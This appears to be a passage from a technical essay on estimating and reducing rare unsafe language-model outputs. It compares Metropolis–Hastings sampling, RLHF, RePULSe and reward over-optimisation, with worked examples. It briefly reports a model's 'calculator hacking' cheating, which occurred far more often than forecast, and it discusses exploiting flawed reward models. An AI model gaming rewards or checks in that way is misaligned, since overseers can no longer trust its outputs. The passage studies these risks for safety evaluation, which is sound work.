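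The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the spread between chains with the spread within them. For long chains it is approximately

GR = 1 + (variance of the chains' averages) / (average variance within a chain).

If all the chains have converged, their averages are nearly equal and the statistic is close to 1. The threshold of 1.1 still allows the averages to have a standard deviation about 0.3 times that of the samples within a chain.

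The formula uses only text that the chains produced, so a region that none of them visited has no effect on it. Suppose half of a tilted target is text with an index around 8 and the other half has an index around 12, each with a standard deviation of 1, and no chain crosses between them. If all ten chains start in the first half, their averages agree and the statistic is about 1.0. If one of the ten starts in the second half, the statistic rises to 2.6.

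The rule for dropping samples then keeps the run in which every chain missed half the target and discards the run in which one chain found that half. Resampling the chains doesn't help with the first run, because none of them contains the missing text.

Engineers face the same problem when they estimate how often structures fail. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, note that when a structure can fail in several distinct ways, chains can get trapped in one part of the space, which makes the estimated failure probability inaccurate.

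Ten chains is also a small sample. If none of them reaches a region, a new chain could still have up to a 26% chance of reaching it, at 95% confidence. Dorman and colleagues often saw strongly tilted chains get stuck on a single extreme text. They suggested swapping texts between chains with different tilts, a form of replica exchange, but did not test it.

### Text that is hard to read but easy to predict

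In a further 2.1 million completions, some of the text that the index rated hardest had a high probability under the model. In one story, the rhinoceros has a friend called "Trurururu", and the syllable "ru" soon repeats more than 50 times. No text in the training data looks like this. The index treats the string as one very long word, so it rates nonsense as difficult prose, much as a faulty safety score can rate harmful text as safe.

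A language model gives high probability to continuing a repetition once it has begun. If 60 repeated tokens each have probability 0.95, together they lower the log-probability by only 3 nats, while 60 ordinary tokens with probability 0.3 each lower it by 72. A repetitive story can therefore be more probable than any particular ordinary story, yet repetitive stories can still be rare because there are far more ordinary ones. The strings of periods that trapped BERT chains were probably a similar case.

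This text is also why Dorman and colleagues capped the index at 15. A story of 30 words in three sentences, with 120 characters, has an index of 2.4. If one four-letter word grows to 120 letters, the index jumps to 20.6. At θ = 1, a chain on that story would accept a move to a story with an index of 15 only about 0.4% of the time. With the cap, it always accepts the move. The cap also fits the index's normal range of 1 to 14. But it groups everything above 15 together, so the results can't show how the probability falls above 15.

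### How many samples a safety bound requires

Suppose a developer draws n independent responses and finds none that are unsafe. If the true unsafe rate is r, the probability of this result is (1 − r)^n. Setting it to 5% and solving for r gives an upper bound at 95% confidence:

r ≤ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the developer needs about 300,000 clean responses. One unsafe response among n raises the bound to about 4.7/n. Estimating the rate takes many more responses than bounding it. For a standard error of 10% of the rate, the developer needs about 100 unsafe responses, which takes about 10 million responses in total if the rate is 1 in 100,000.

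Successive samples from a chain resemble each other, so they count for less. If the correlation between samples shrinks by a factor ρ with each step, n steps are worth about

n × (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ)

independent samples when estimating an average. This is the effective sample size. With ρ = 0.9, bounding the rate at 1 in 100,000 would take very roughly 5.7 million steps instead of 300,000.

In the two-group chain, ρ is the factor λ. Almost every step on the ordinary prompt therefore counts as an independent sample, but a million steps on the hostile prompt are equivalent to only about 50 independent samples.

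A safer test runs the whole sampler from scratch for each sample and checks only the response it returns. The 3/n bound then applies even if the chains have not converged. At 17 candidates per run, 300,000 runs require 5.1 million responses, or about 307 million with QAlign's 1,024 steps. The bound covers only the kinds of prompts tested and the unsafe text that the judge recognises. If the judge detects half of that text, the developer needs twice as many runs for the same bound.

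### Harmful answers from chat models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how often five safety-trained models comply with harmful requests. They drew 10,000 responses to each of 313 requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of requests. With 10,000 random samples per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

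Another model judged the answers, and its mistakes could account for some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one safe answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have at least one harmful answer even if the tested model never gave any. The lower figure for Olmo suggests that the judge's error rate was lower than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

To reduce the sampling required, Angell and colleagues made a less safe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled from this version and weighted each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The estimates matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000. Unlike a Metropolis–Hastings chain, this method draws independent samples, but it requires access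 to the model's weights.

The direct samples can't confirm estimates far below 1 in 10,000, and the comparison left out requests whose direct samples contained no harmful answers. The method can also badly underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely produces a kind of harmful answer that the original sometimes gives.

Small changes in wording had large effects. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording to 0.0015 with the worst of 25 paraphrases. A bound for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to how a model will behave with real users.

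### Searching for rare prompts

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) varied the prompt and had the model choose its output deterministically. They generated random prompts from eight distributions, such as strings of English words or Python tokens, and asked how often a small model with one, two or four layers would rank a particular token first. They measured token probabilities with about 4.3 billion random prompts, then chose 256 target tokens for each model and distribution with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only 65,536 model calls.

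One method ran Metropolis–Hastings over prompts, with a target proportional to

(prompt's original probability) × exp(model's raw score for the token / T).

The temperature T controls the strength of the tilt. At each step, the chain proposed changing one token of the prompt, guided by the gradient of the score. Metropolis–Hastings worked better on the larger models, while a simpler method that treated the prompt's tokens as independent worked better on the smaller ones. Both worked better than methods that extrapolate from the model's internal activations or output scores without searching for prompts that cause the rare output.

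These comparisons depended on rescaling each method's estimates using the known probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. Wu and Hilton did this because many estimates were exactly zero, where their error measure is undefined. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) replaces the error measure with one that allows zeros, and searches internal activations instead of prompts, which makes the search less likely to find nothing. Its method often did better when overestimates and underestimates counted equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more.

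Search has a more basic limit, which Wu and Hilton illustrate with a cryptographic hash function. Finding an input that produces a given hash is practically impossible, but the hash's probability is easy to estimate because the function's outputs behave like random numbers. A model could likewise have a failure that no search finds, and a search-based estimate of its probability would then be zero.

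In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) apply Metropolis–Hastings to prompts for much larger models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They raise a threshold in stages instead of tilting. If each stage keeps the most extreme tenth of prompts, and 20% of those left after four stages cross the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1⁴ × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. They studied excessively long or repetitive responses, which can be measured on a natural scale. Their prompts are artificial token sequences, and they caution that the results don't estimate rates in deployment.

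### Extrapolating to deployment

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the risk from prompts too rare to appear in a small evaluation in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each test prompt, they measure the probability q that the model produces a harmful output and convert it to a score, −ln(−ln q). They then fit a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare each one is, and extend it to forecast the highest score in a larger set of prompts.

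A straight line on this scale means that −ln q shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the worst prompt in 100 has q = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has q = 10⁻⁴, then −ln q has shrunk by a third. Shrinking it by a third twice more gives q = 0.017 for the worst prompt in 100,000.

When Jones and colleagues forecast misuse risk for 90,000 queries from only 900, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their tests of the worst query, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful output or keyword rather than of any harmful answer. The largest extrapolation covered three orders of magnitude, and the test and deployment prompts always came from the same distribution.

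Extrapolation fails when the worst deployment prompts are of a kind the evaluation happens to lack. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tested the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, measuring the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its worst cases easier to forecast.

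Failures can cluster in a narrow set of inputs. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports that about 82% of one model's errors on variants of a mathematics problem occurred when a particular fraction in the problem was 2/7. An evaluation that left out that value would have made the model look far more reliable than it was.

Large AI developers can sample more directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations and had a new OpenAI model write the next response. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. In one preregistered test, they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour at rates of at least 0.003%. Under the 3/n rule, 100,000 conversations without such misbehaviour would rule out that rate.

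One of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 was far too low. Williams and colleagues predicted that a form of cheating they call calculator hacking would appear in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which a larger sample would not have corrected.

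## Fitting the same target by reinforcement learning

The chat models in the last section learned to refuse harmful requests during training, and they answer without a Metropolis–Hastings chain to correct their outputs. If the training method is RLHF, it has the same target distribution as the chain, but the two methods approximate that target differently and so fail in different ways.

### The identity

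Let q be the trained policy, meaning the model whose weights RLHF adjusts. Substituting π = p exp(r/β)/Z into its KL divergence from the target gives, with averages over responses from q,

KL(q‖π) = average of [ln(q/p) − r/β + ln Z] = KL(q‖p) − (average of r)/β + ln Z.

Rearranging,

(average of r)/β − KL(q‖p) = ln Z − KL(q‖π).

RLHF maximises the left side. Since Z does not depend on q, this is the same as minimising KL(q‖π), so the best possible policy is π itself.

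On the ordinary prompt from the two-group example, r/β is 0 for safe text and ln 0.001, or −6.91, for unsafe text. The objective is −0.069 for the base model and ln Z, or −0.010, for an exact copy of the target. The difference, 0.059 nats, is the base model's divergence from the target. A policy that is unsafe ten times as often as the target falls only 0.00014 short of the maximum, so training, like a chain, can match the target almost perfectly overall and still have a large relative error in the probability of unsafe text.

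*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) uses this identity to connect training with sampling. Statisticians approximate a difficult posterior either by searching a family of simpler distributions for a close match (variational inference), as RLHF does, or by drawing samples, often with a Markov chain, as Metropolis–Hastings does. The paper also distinguishes a badly chosen target from a poor approximation to it. Switching from training to sampling can improve only the approximation.

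This argument depends on the KL penalty. Without it, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want.

### What limits each method

A real policy is a neural network, so training can only choose among the distributions that its weights can express. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, points out that the identity still applies, so the best policy in any restricted set is the one with the smallest KL(q‖π). But the objective averages over the training prompts, so the policy's behaviour on other prompts depends on generalisation. When the policy answers a user, no later step corrects its probabilities. By contrast, a Metropolis–Hastings chain scores responses to the user's actual prompt, and its error depends on how many steps it runs.

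On the hostile prompt, only one response in 10,000 from the base model is safe, and each new chain has to find a safe one again. A policy in training can learn from these rare safe responses, and perhaps from refusals to similar prompts. If training raises the refusal rate to 90%, a single draw from the policy is far safer than the output of a 17-candidate chain on the base model, which is unsafe 99.8% of the time. If the prompt is unlike anything in training, the policy may still comply almost every time.

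A developer can also use the trained policy as an independent proposal for the original target. The acceptance rule then compares the weights p(y|x) s(y) / q(y|x), which requires token probabilities from both models. Suppose the policy refuses the hostile prompt 90% of the time and otherwise matches the target within each group. The unsafe rate is then 10% after one candidate, 1.8% after two and 1.1% after three, close to the target's 1.0%. With proposals from the base model, reaching 2% took about 45,000 candidates. However, the chain converges slowly if the policy almost never produces some kind of response that the target contains.

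### Why training can drop a whole mode

A mode is a group of similar responses that holds a substantial share of the probability. KL(q‖π) is an average over responses from q, so a response that q never produces adds exactly zero to it, as *TMPO* (2026) notes in work on diffusion models. If q leaves out a region with target probability m and is otherwise perfect, then

KL(q‖π) = −ln(1 − m).

If q omits part of the target π and is proportional to π elsewhere, KL(q‖π) is 0.69 nats when the omitted part holds half of π's probability and 0.11 nats when it holds a tenth. KL(π‖q) is infinite in both cases.

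A policy that could represent any distribution would still do best by matching π. A network that can't match π exactly may do better by dropping modes, because the objective penalises misplaced probability more heavily than a missing mode. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) calls this divergence "relatively indifferent to ignoring modes".

Dymetman gives an example with five responses, three of them valid. The reward is 1 for a valid response and 0 for an invalid one.

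| Distribution | Valid A | Valid B | Valid C | Invalid D | Invalid E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Base model restricted to valid responses | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Broad policy | 0.186 | 0.409 | 0.335 | 0.028 | 0.042 |
| Concentrated policy | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

As β falls, the target approaches the restricted base model. The broad policy is within a total variation distance of 0.07 of it, and the concentrated policy is 0.54 away. But the concentrated policy is valid 98% of the time, against 93% for the broad one. That advantage adds 0.05/β nats to the concentrated policy's objective relative to the broad one's, while its greater distance from the base model subtracts 0.78 nats. The concentrated policy therefore has the higher RLHF objective whenever β is below about 0.064.

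If valid means safe, the concentrated policy is safer, but a severe penalty on unsafe text may push a model towards a few stock refusals that aren't very useful. The policy can also miss the safe mode. On the hostile prompt, a policy that always complies has a divergence of about 4.6 nats from a target that is 99% safe. Policy gradients can't reduce this large penalty if training never samples a refusal.

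When flagged text scores exactly zero, the target excludes it. A standard language model gives every response some probability, so its KL divergence from that target is infinite. Dymetman concludes that training can't minimise this divergence directly and can only approach the target by lowering β. A Metropolis–Hastings chain, by contrast, rejects every flagged candidate once it has reached allowed text.

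Experiments on mathematical reasoning fit this account. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) reports that a penalty in RLHF's usual direction produced one style of solution, while a penalty in the opposite direction produced several. The penalty measures distance from the reference model rather than from π, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about fitting π.

### Text that training never samples

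The simplest policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, changes the weights in the direction

average over responses from q of (r(y) − b) × gradient of ln q(y|x),

where b is a baseline, such as the average reward of other responses to the prompt. Training estimates this average from samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, point out that a bad response has its probability directly reduced only if training samples it. Otherwise its probability changes only indirectly, because other responses become more likely or because the model generalises from similar text.

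The two-group example shows how slow this becomes. Let a be the policy's probability of unsafe text and g the reward gap between safe and unsafe text, and suppose that training adjusts only the log-odds of unsafe text. Without a KL penalty, the average gradient on the log-odds is −g a(1 − a). A small change in the log-odds changes a by a(1 − a) times as much, so when a is small, it shrinks at a rate of about g a² and 1/a grows steadily. Going from 1% to 0.1% adds 900 to 1/a, and going from 0.1% to 0.01% adds 9,000, so each tenfold reduction takes ten times as long as the one before.

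That calculation assumes exact averages. In practice, a training run that samples 100,000 responses has only about a 10% chance of including a particular response with probability one in a million. A Metropolis–Hastings chain doesn't need earlier samples of that response, because the acceptance rule applies the safety score whenever the proposal generates it.

### Searching for bad outputs during training

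The method of Zhao and colleagues, RePULSe, trains a second model to find the text that ordinary training misses. This model learns to sample from a distribution proportional to

q(y|x) exp(−k r(y)),

where k sets how strongly low rewards count. It is the same kind of tilt that Dorman and colleagues used to find hard-to-read stories. RePULSe weights the second model's samples to correct for imperfect learning, then adds a term to the training loss that lowers the main model's log-probability of them.

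In the two-group example, if the second model reliably finds unsafe text, the push on the log-odds no longer fades as a shrinks, so the unsafe probability falls exponentially with training time. Zhao and colleagues train the second model with KL(π‖q)-style matching, the mode-covering direction, to help it find many kinds of bad output.

The first test of RePULSe used DistilGPT2, a small language model, with the prompt "This man is a" and two-token completions. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and a bad output was any completion containing a token from a list of mostly swear words. The completions were short enough to calculate the total probability of bad outputs exactly. Standard training reduced this probability quickly at first and then made little further progress, while RePULSe reduced it to a much lower level. The two methods had nearly the same average reward. There was no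 KL penalty, and by the end typical outputs included "member member", which illustrates the collapse that Korbak and colleagues describe.

Two further tests did include a KL penalty and trained on 20,000 prompts, some of them adversarial.

| | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Maximum response length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
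| Reward that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| β | 0.2 | 2 |
| Held-out responses per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

RePULSe needs samples from two models, so Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same number of samples and updated RePULSe's main model half as many times as the other methods' models. RePULSe still achieved a better trade-off between bad outputs and average return (reward minus the KL penalty), at least at low rates of bad output. It also appeared to resist an automated jailbreak better, though that test covered only ten prompts.

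The improvement depended on training close to convergence. With weaker KL penalties, RePULSe did much worse than standard methods that had made twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a base model that rarely produces bad text may give the second model too little to learn from. They add that a capable version of this second model would be dangerous if it leaked.

The evaluations can't show that bad outputs are very rare. Even if none of 10,000 responses were bad, that would rule out only rates above about 0.03%. The evaluations also identified bad outputs with the same reward model used in training, so harmful text that it rated highly would have been neither discouraged in training nor counted in evaluation.

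RePULSe departs from the RLHF target by design, because any policy that produces bad text less often than π must have a lower average return. In the second test, with β = 2, the RLHF target reduces the odds of a response with reward −7 against one with reward 5 by a factor of only about 400. A developer who finds that too lenient can change the score or β, and a chain could then sample from the new target without retraining.

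### Power-RLOO: training a model to match the power target

Power sampling offers a more direct comparison, because training and sampling can pursue exactly the same target. The power target's score corresponds to a reward of β(α − 1) ln p(y|x). Talwar and colleagues use this fact to train a model towards the power target, in a method they call Power-RLOO. RLOO stands for REINFORCE leave-one-out, in which the baseline for each response comes from the other responses in the batch. The training loss is

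average over responses from q of [ln q(y|x) − α ln p(y|x)] = KL(q‖π) − ln Z.

Both probabilities on the left are easy to compute, so we can estimate the loss from the policy's samples alone. We can't do this for a long chain, because we can't calculate the probability that it returns a particular response. A falling loss means the policy's fit is improving, but we can't tell how much error remains because Z is unknown. The estimate also uses only the policy's own samples, so it may barely change if the policy misses a mode of the target.

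The policy samples at temperature 1/α throughout, so it starts as ordinary low-temperature sampling and has to learn only how each token affects the probability of what follows. Talwar and colleagues raised α through 1.5, 2, 3 and 4, with 200 updates at each value. They trained a small set of added weights and kept the original model fixed.

The table gives single-attempt accuracy in percent at α = 4. Power-SMC is the particle sampler from the previous comparison of power samplers.

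| Model and benchmark | Low temperature | Best-of-n | Power-SMC | Power-RLOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH500 | 75.4 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GPQA | 35.1 | 36.5 | 35.8 | 41.0 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 46.6 | 43.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 29.4 | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.2 |

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Power-RLOO had the highest accuracy on both benchmarks. Its lead over Power-SMC on MATH500 is seven or eight problems, from a single training run. Its lead on GPQA is larger, at about ten questions out of 198. On Phi-3.5-mini, Power-RLOO was three points behind Power-SMC on MATH500. According to the paper's discussion, best-of-n also beat Power-RLOO on GPQA, but the paper's results show the opposite for both models.

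Talwar and colleagues conclude that a closer fit helps only when the base model already suits the task. Their evidence for the closer fit is that the loss fell and that, on one MATH500 question, the log-probabilities of Power-RLOO's samples rose with α, as the target requires, while those of Power-SMC's samples did not. Power-RLOO therefore likely follows changes in the target better than Power-SMC does, but a policy that had dropped most of the target's modes could produce the same results.

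### A closer fit that produced worse answers

On the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which has no chat training, Power-RLOO collapsed into degenerate short answers, and Talwar and colleagues reported no accuracy for it. Power-SMC reached 70.6% on MATH500 with the same model and nominal target.

The target itself explains the collapse. Suppose the most likely full solution to a problem has probability e⁻³⁰, or about 10⁻¹³. At α = 4, each full solution's weight is its probability times the cube of that probability. The cube is at most e⁻⁹⁰ and the probabilities sum to at most 1, so all full solutions together have a weight of at most e⁻⁹⁰, or about 10⁻³⁹. If the base model gives a blank answer one time in a thousand, the blank answer has a weight of 10⁻¹² and gets almost all of the target's probability. Talwar and colleagues argue that the samplers and best-of-n avoid this outcome because they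 do not converge.

They credit chat training with protecting the instruct model, since it teaches a model how long answers usually are, but that may be only part of the explanation. In the example above, a blank answer with a base probability of one in a billion would still have over a thousand times the weight of all full solutions together. Power-RLOO drew 256,000 responses in training, which would give it at most about a 0.03% chance of drawing that blank answer. The instruct model may therefore have kept giving sensible answers because its training never sampled the part of the target that would have ruined it, just as short chains rarely reached the region that the mistaken safety score overrated.

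### Cost per prompt and in total

Power-RLOO drew 32 responses to each of 10 questions for every update, or 256,000 responses over 800 updates. After training, each answer takes one ordinary generation. Karan and Du's chain generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary decoding, or about eight extra responses per prompt. Counting only generated text, these extra responses exceed the training total after about 32,000 prompts. With Power-SMC's 64 parallel responses, this happens after about 4,100 prompts.

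The true break-even points are higher, because training also computes gradients and scores each response under two versions of the model, but a widely used service would still pass them quickly. A chain takes less compute for a small number of difficult prompts, or when the safety score changes often, since a new score takes effect on the next prompt.

### Training on samples from a chain

A model can also learn from a chain's output, which moves the sampling computation into training. If the chain has converged, fine-tuning on its samples minimises KL(π‖q). *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) notes that this direction of KL covers modes but requires samples from the target, which are usually unavailable. If the chain has not converged, its samples come from a different distribution, and the model learns to reproduce their errors.

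This direction also penalises unsafe text less. On the ordinary prompt, a policy that is unsafe 1% of the time has a divergence of 0.059 nats in the direction RLHF minimises and 0.010 in this one. A model trained on good samples may therefore cover the whole target distribution and still produce too much text outside it.

*Finetuning with Sampling* uses a short chain to rewrite expert answers to resemble what the base model would write. The target is the base model restricted to responses equivalent to the expert's, such as those that use the expert's information and reach the right answer.

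1. The chain builds a response in blocks, as Karan and Du's sampler does.
2. At each step, it keeps the beginning and asks the base model to continue in its own words, with the expert answer in the prompt.
3. The acceptance rule compares the old and new text using the base model's probabilities without the expert answer, corrected for the proposal probabilities.
4. The model then trains on the final rewrites in the ordinary supervised way.

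As long as every text stays equivalent to the expert's, the rewrites' KL divergence from the base model can't increase from one step to the next. This is because a step that leaves the target distribution unchanged can't increase the divergence from the target, which differs from the divergence from the base model only by a constant when all texts are equivalent to the expert's.

The experiments used ten steps per block. The table compares these ten steps with a single rewrite and no acceptance steps, on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Prior skills are measured by average accuracy on five general benchmarks after training.

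| Training data | Chemistry | Prior skills after chemistry | Medicine | Prior skills after medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 59.7 | 35.3 | 59.7 |
| Expert answers | 61.8 | 52.0 | 44.8 | 35.3 |
| Single rewrite | 61.3 | 55.8 | 45.7 | 51.2 |
| Chain rewrites | 66.0 | 58.6 | 45.8 | 51.6 |

In chemistry, the chain added almost five points to the accuracy of a single rewrite and preserved more of the model's earlier skills, but in medicine it added almost nothing. On difficult mathematics problems, a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, scored 49.5% after training on chain rewrites, compared with 24.3% after training on expert answers and 45.7% after GRPO. Applying GRPO after training on chain rewrites raised the score to 54.5%.

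By the paper's formula, preparing each training example takes about a hundred times as many tokens as a response of the maximum length (1,856 tokens). This is a lot of computation, but the developer does it only once per example, and it adds no computation when users query the model.

The same recipe could in principle produce safety training data, with "equivalent to the expert's answer" replaced by "safe", but the acceptance rule would also have to reject every unsafe candidate. The published algorithm relies on the prompt to keep the rewrites correct, and its acceptance rule doesn't check them. If the proposal can produce any text, a chain with that rule converges to the unrestricted base model. Ten steps from a safe answer may stay safe, but in a much longer run the probability of an unsafe response would approach the base model's.

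## When the safety score is wrong

A converged chain, a perfectly fitted policy and an exact rejection sampler all sample text with probability proportional to p times s. They therefore all reproduce the errors in the score, and running the chain longer or training the policy more cannot correct them.

### How reweighting makes missed text more common

The target multiplies the base probability of a response by s(y)/Z. Since Z is the average score under the base model, any response that scores above average, including harmful text wrongly scored as safe, is more likely under the target than under the base model.

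Suppose the score is a classifier's estimate, between 0 and 1, that a response is safe. On some prompt, 90% of the base model's text is harmful and scores close to 0, 9.9% is safe and scores 1, and the remaining 0.1% is harmful but wrongly scores 1. Z is then about 0.1, so the target multiplies the probability of the misclassified text by 1/Z, or 10, raising it from 0.1% to 1%. The target is still far safer than the base model, whose text is harmful 90.1% of the time, but almost all of the target's harmful text is text that the classifier scores as safe.

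A simple filter avoids this amplification if it draws one response and replaces flagged text with a stock refusal. Users then see the missed text 0.1% of the time. If the filter redraws flagged text up to four times before refusing, they see it 0.41% of the time. The full tenfold increase comes from requiring the system to always return an answer that passes.

Reweighting can raise the total rate of unsafe text if the classifier flags too much safe text. Suppose 0.6% of a model's responses to a harmless prompt are unsafe, and the classifier flags five-sixths of them. If it also flags 90% of the safe responses, the unsafe share rises to about 1% of the responses that pass. When scores are either 0 or 1, reweighting lowers the unsafe share only if the classifier passes a larger fraction of safe text than of unsafe text.

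The amplification is strongest on prompts where the base model most often writes unsafe text. On the hostile prompt from the two-group example, Z is about 0.0001, so text that wrongly scores 1 becomes almost 10,000 times as likely. If the base model writes some kind of harmful response once in a million times and the score misses it, that kind makes up about 1% of the target. A second classifier helps only if its mistakes differ from those of the first. In the example with 90% flagged text, a second classifier that caught nine-tenths of the missed text and passed all the safe text would cut the missed text's share of the target from 1% to 0.1%.

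### Why a fixed target can still be safer than best-of-n

Optimising a flawed reward harder can lower a model's performance on the real objective. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) credits Gao, Schulman and Hilton with this concept, called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found in 2022 that true performance starts to fall once RLHF moves the model too far from the base model in KL divergence.

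A fixed target limits this pressure. Suppose a harmful region has base probability one in a million, the reward model rates it 1 point above all other text, and β is 0.2. The target multiplies the region's odds by e⁵, or about 148, and a chain that starts from the base model never exceeds that level, however many steps it runs. Best-of-n, by contrast, returns text from the region whenever one of its n draws lands there, which becomes more likely as n grows.

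| Candidates | Best-of-n | Metropolis–Hastings, independent proposals |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.010% | 0.007% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 0.015% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 0.015% |

This advantage is consistent with the experiments in which QAlign's accuracy kept rising after best-of-n's had started to fall, but it depends on β. Lowering β from 0.2 to 0.1 raises the region's share of the target to 2.2%, and lowering it to 0.05 raises the share to 99.8%.

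Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analyse how much damage a flawed reward can do. Let D be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the base model. For a sampler with output distribution μ, let C be the average of μ(y|x)/p(y|x) over the sampler's own responses, which measures how strongly it concentrates on text that is rare under the base model. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives

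average size of the reward error on the sampler's responses ≤ √(C × D).

Best-of-n never returns a response more than n times as often as the base model does, so C is at most n and the bound grows as √n. For a fixed target, C stops growing once the sampler converges. In the example with 90% flagged text, C is about 10 and D is 0.001, so the bound is 0.1, ten times the actual average error of 0.01.

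No algorithm can avoid this problem by using more computation. Huang and colleagues prove that for any method there are cases where its true reward falls short of a good policy's by at least a quarter of √(C × D), where C now describes the good policy. On the hostile prompt, a policy that returns only safe text has a C of 10,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, guaranteeing a shortfall below 0.01 would require D below 0.00000016, which is like completely misjudging fewer than one response in six million. No one has shown that reward models are anywhere near that accurate on hostile prompts.

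Best-of-n can do well if the developer chooses n carefully and the good policy never makes any response too much more likely than the base model does. Without the second condition, even the best n can leave an error that shrinks with the cube root of D, although the square root is achievable. Cutting D by a factor of a million would then reduce the error 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

### A more cautious target

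The usual target, with its exponential score, does not achieve the square-root rate in every case either, whatever the value of β. Huang and colleagues replace it with

π(y|x) = p(y|x) × max(0, r(y) − t)/β,

where the constant t makes the probabilities add up to one. The weight now grows in a straight line with the reward. This target maximises the average reward minus a penalty based on the chi-squared divergence, which punishes large ratios of target to base probability much more heavily than KL divergence does. The resulting algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, estimates t from a batch of responses and then uses rejection sampling. It needs a number of draws roughly proportional to 1/β, while rejection sampling from the exponential target can need a number exponential in 1/β.

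Suppose that one response in 10,000 has reward 1, all other text has reward 0, and β is 0.1. The exponential target gives these rare responses a total probability of 69%, while the linear target gives them 0.11%. If they are harmful text that the reward model overrates, the linear target is much safer. But on the hostile prompt the rare responses are the safe ones, and 99.9% of the linear target's outputs would be unsafe. Rewards alone don't distinguish these cases, so limiting the probability of rare high-scoring text also gives up most of the benefit when the score is right. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes the same tension between optimism and pessimism.

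Huang and colleagues tested the method on mathematics and science questions with four reward models. The table gives the percentage gain in accuracy over the base model, Phi-3-Mini, when both methods could use up to 8,192 responses.

| Reward model | GSM8K, best-of-n | GSM8K, linear target | MMLU, best-of-n | MMLU, linear target | MATH, best-of-n | MATH, linear target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
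| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The linear target did better in eight of the twelve comparisons, though many of the differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favours the linear target, because Huang and colleagues used the best β for each case but kept n at 8,192 for best-of-n. The clearest result is for the smallest reward model on GSM8K, where best-of-n gave worse answers than the base model.

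### Catastrophic Goodhart

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward, by keeping it close to the base model. Kwa and colleagues prove that this protection can fail completely. They write the proxy reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value of a response and X is the error. The result concerns rewards with a heavy tail, meaning that for every positive t,

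e^(ta) × (probability that the reward exceeds a)

grows without limit as a increases. Extreme values are then rare, but less rare than under any exponential curve.

By the theorem, if the base model's rewards are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base model at the same time. The theorem assumes that the reward depends only on the finished text, but not that X and V are independent. If V is light-tailed, the average true value also can't end up above the base model's as the KL divergence goes to zero. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

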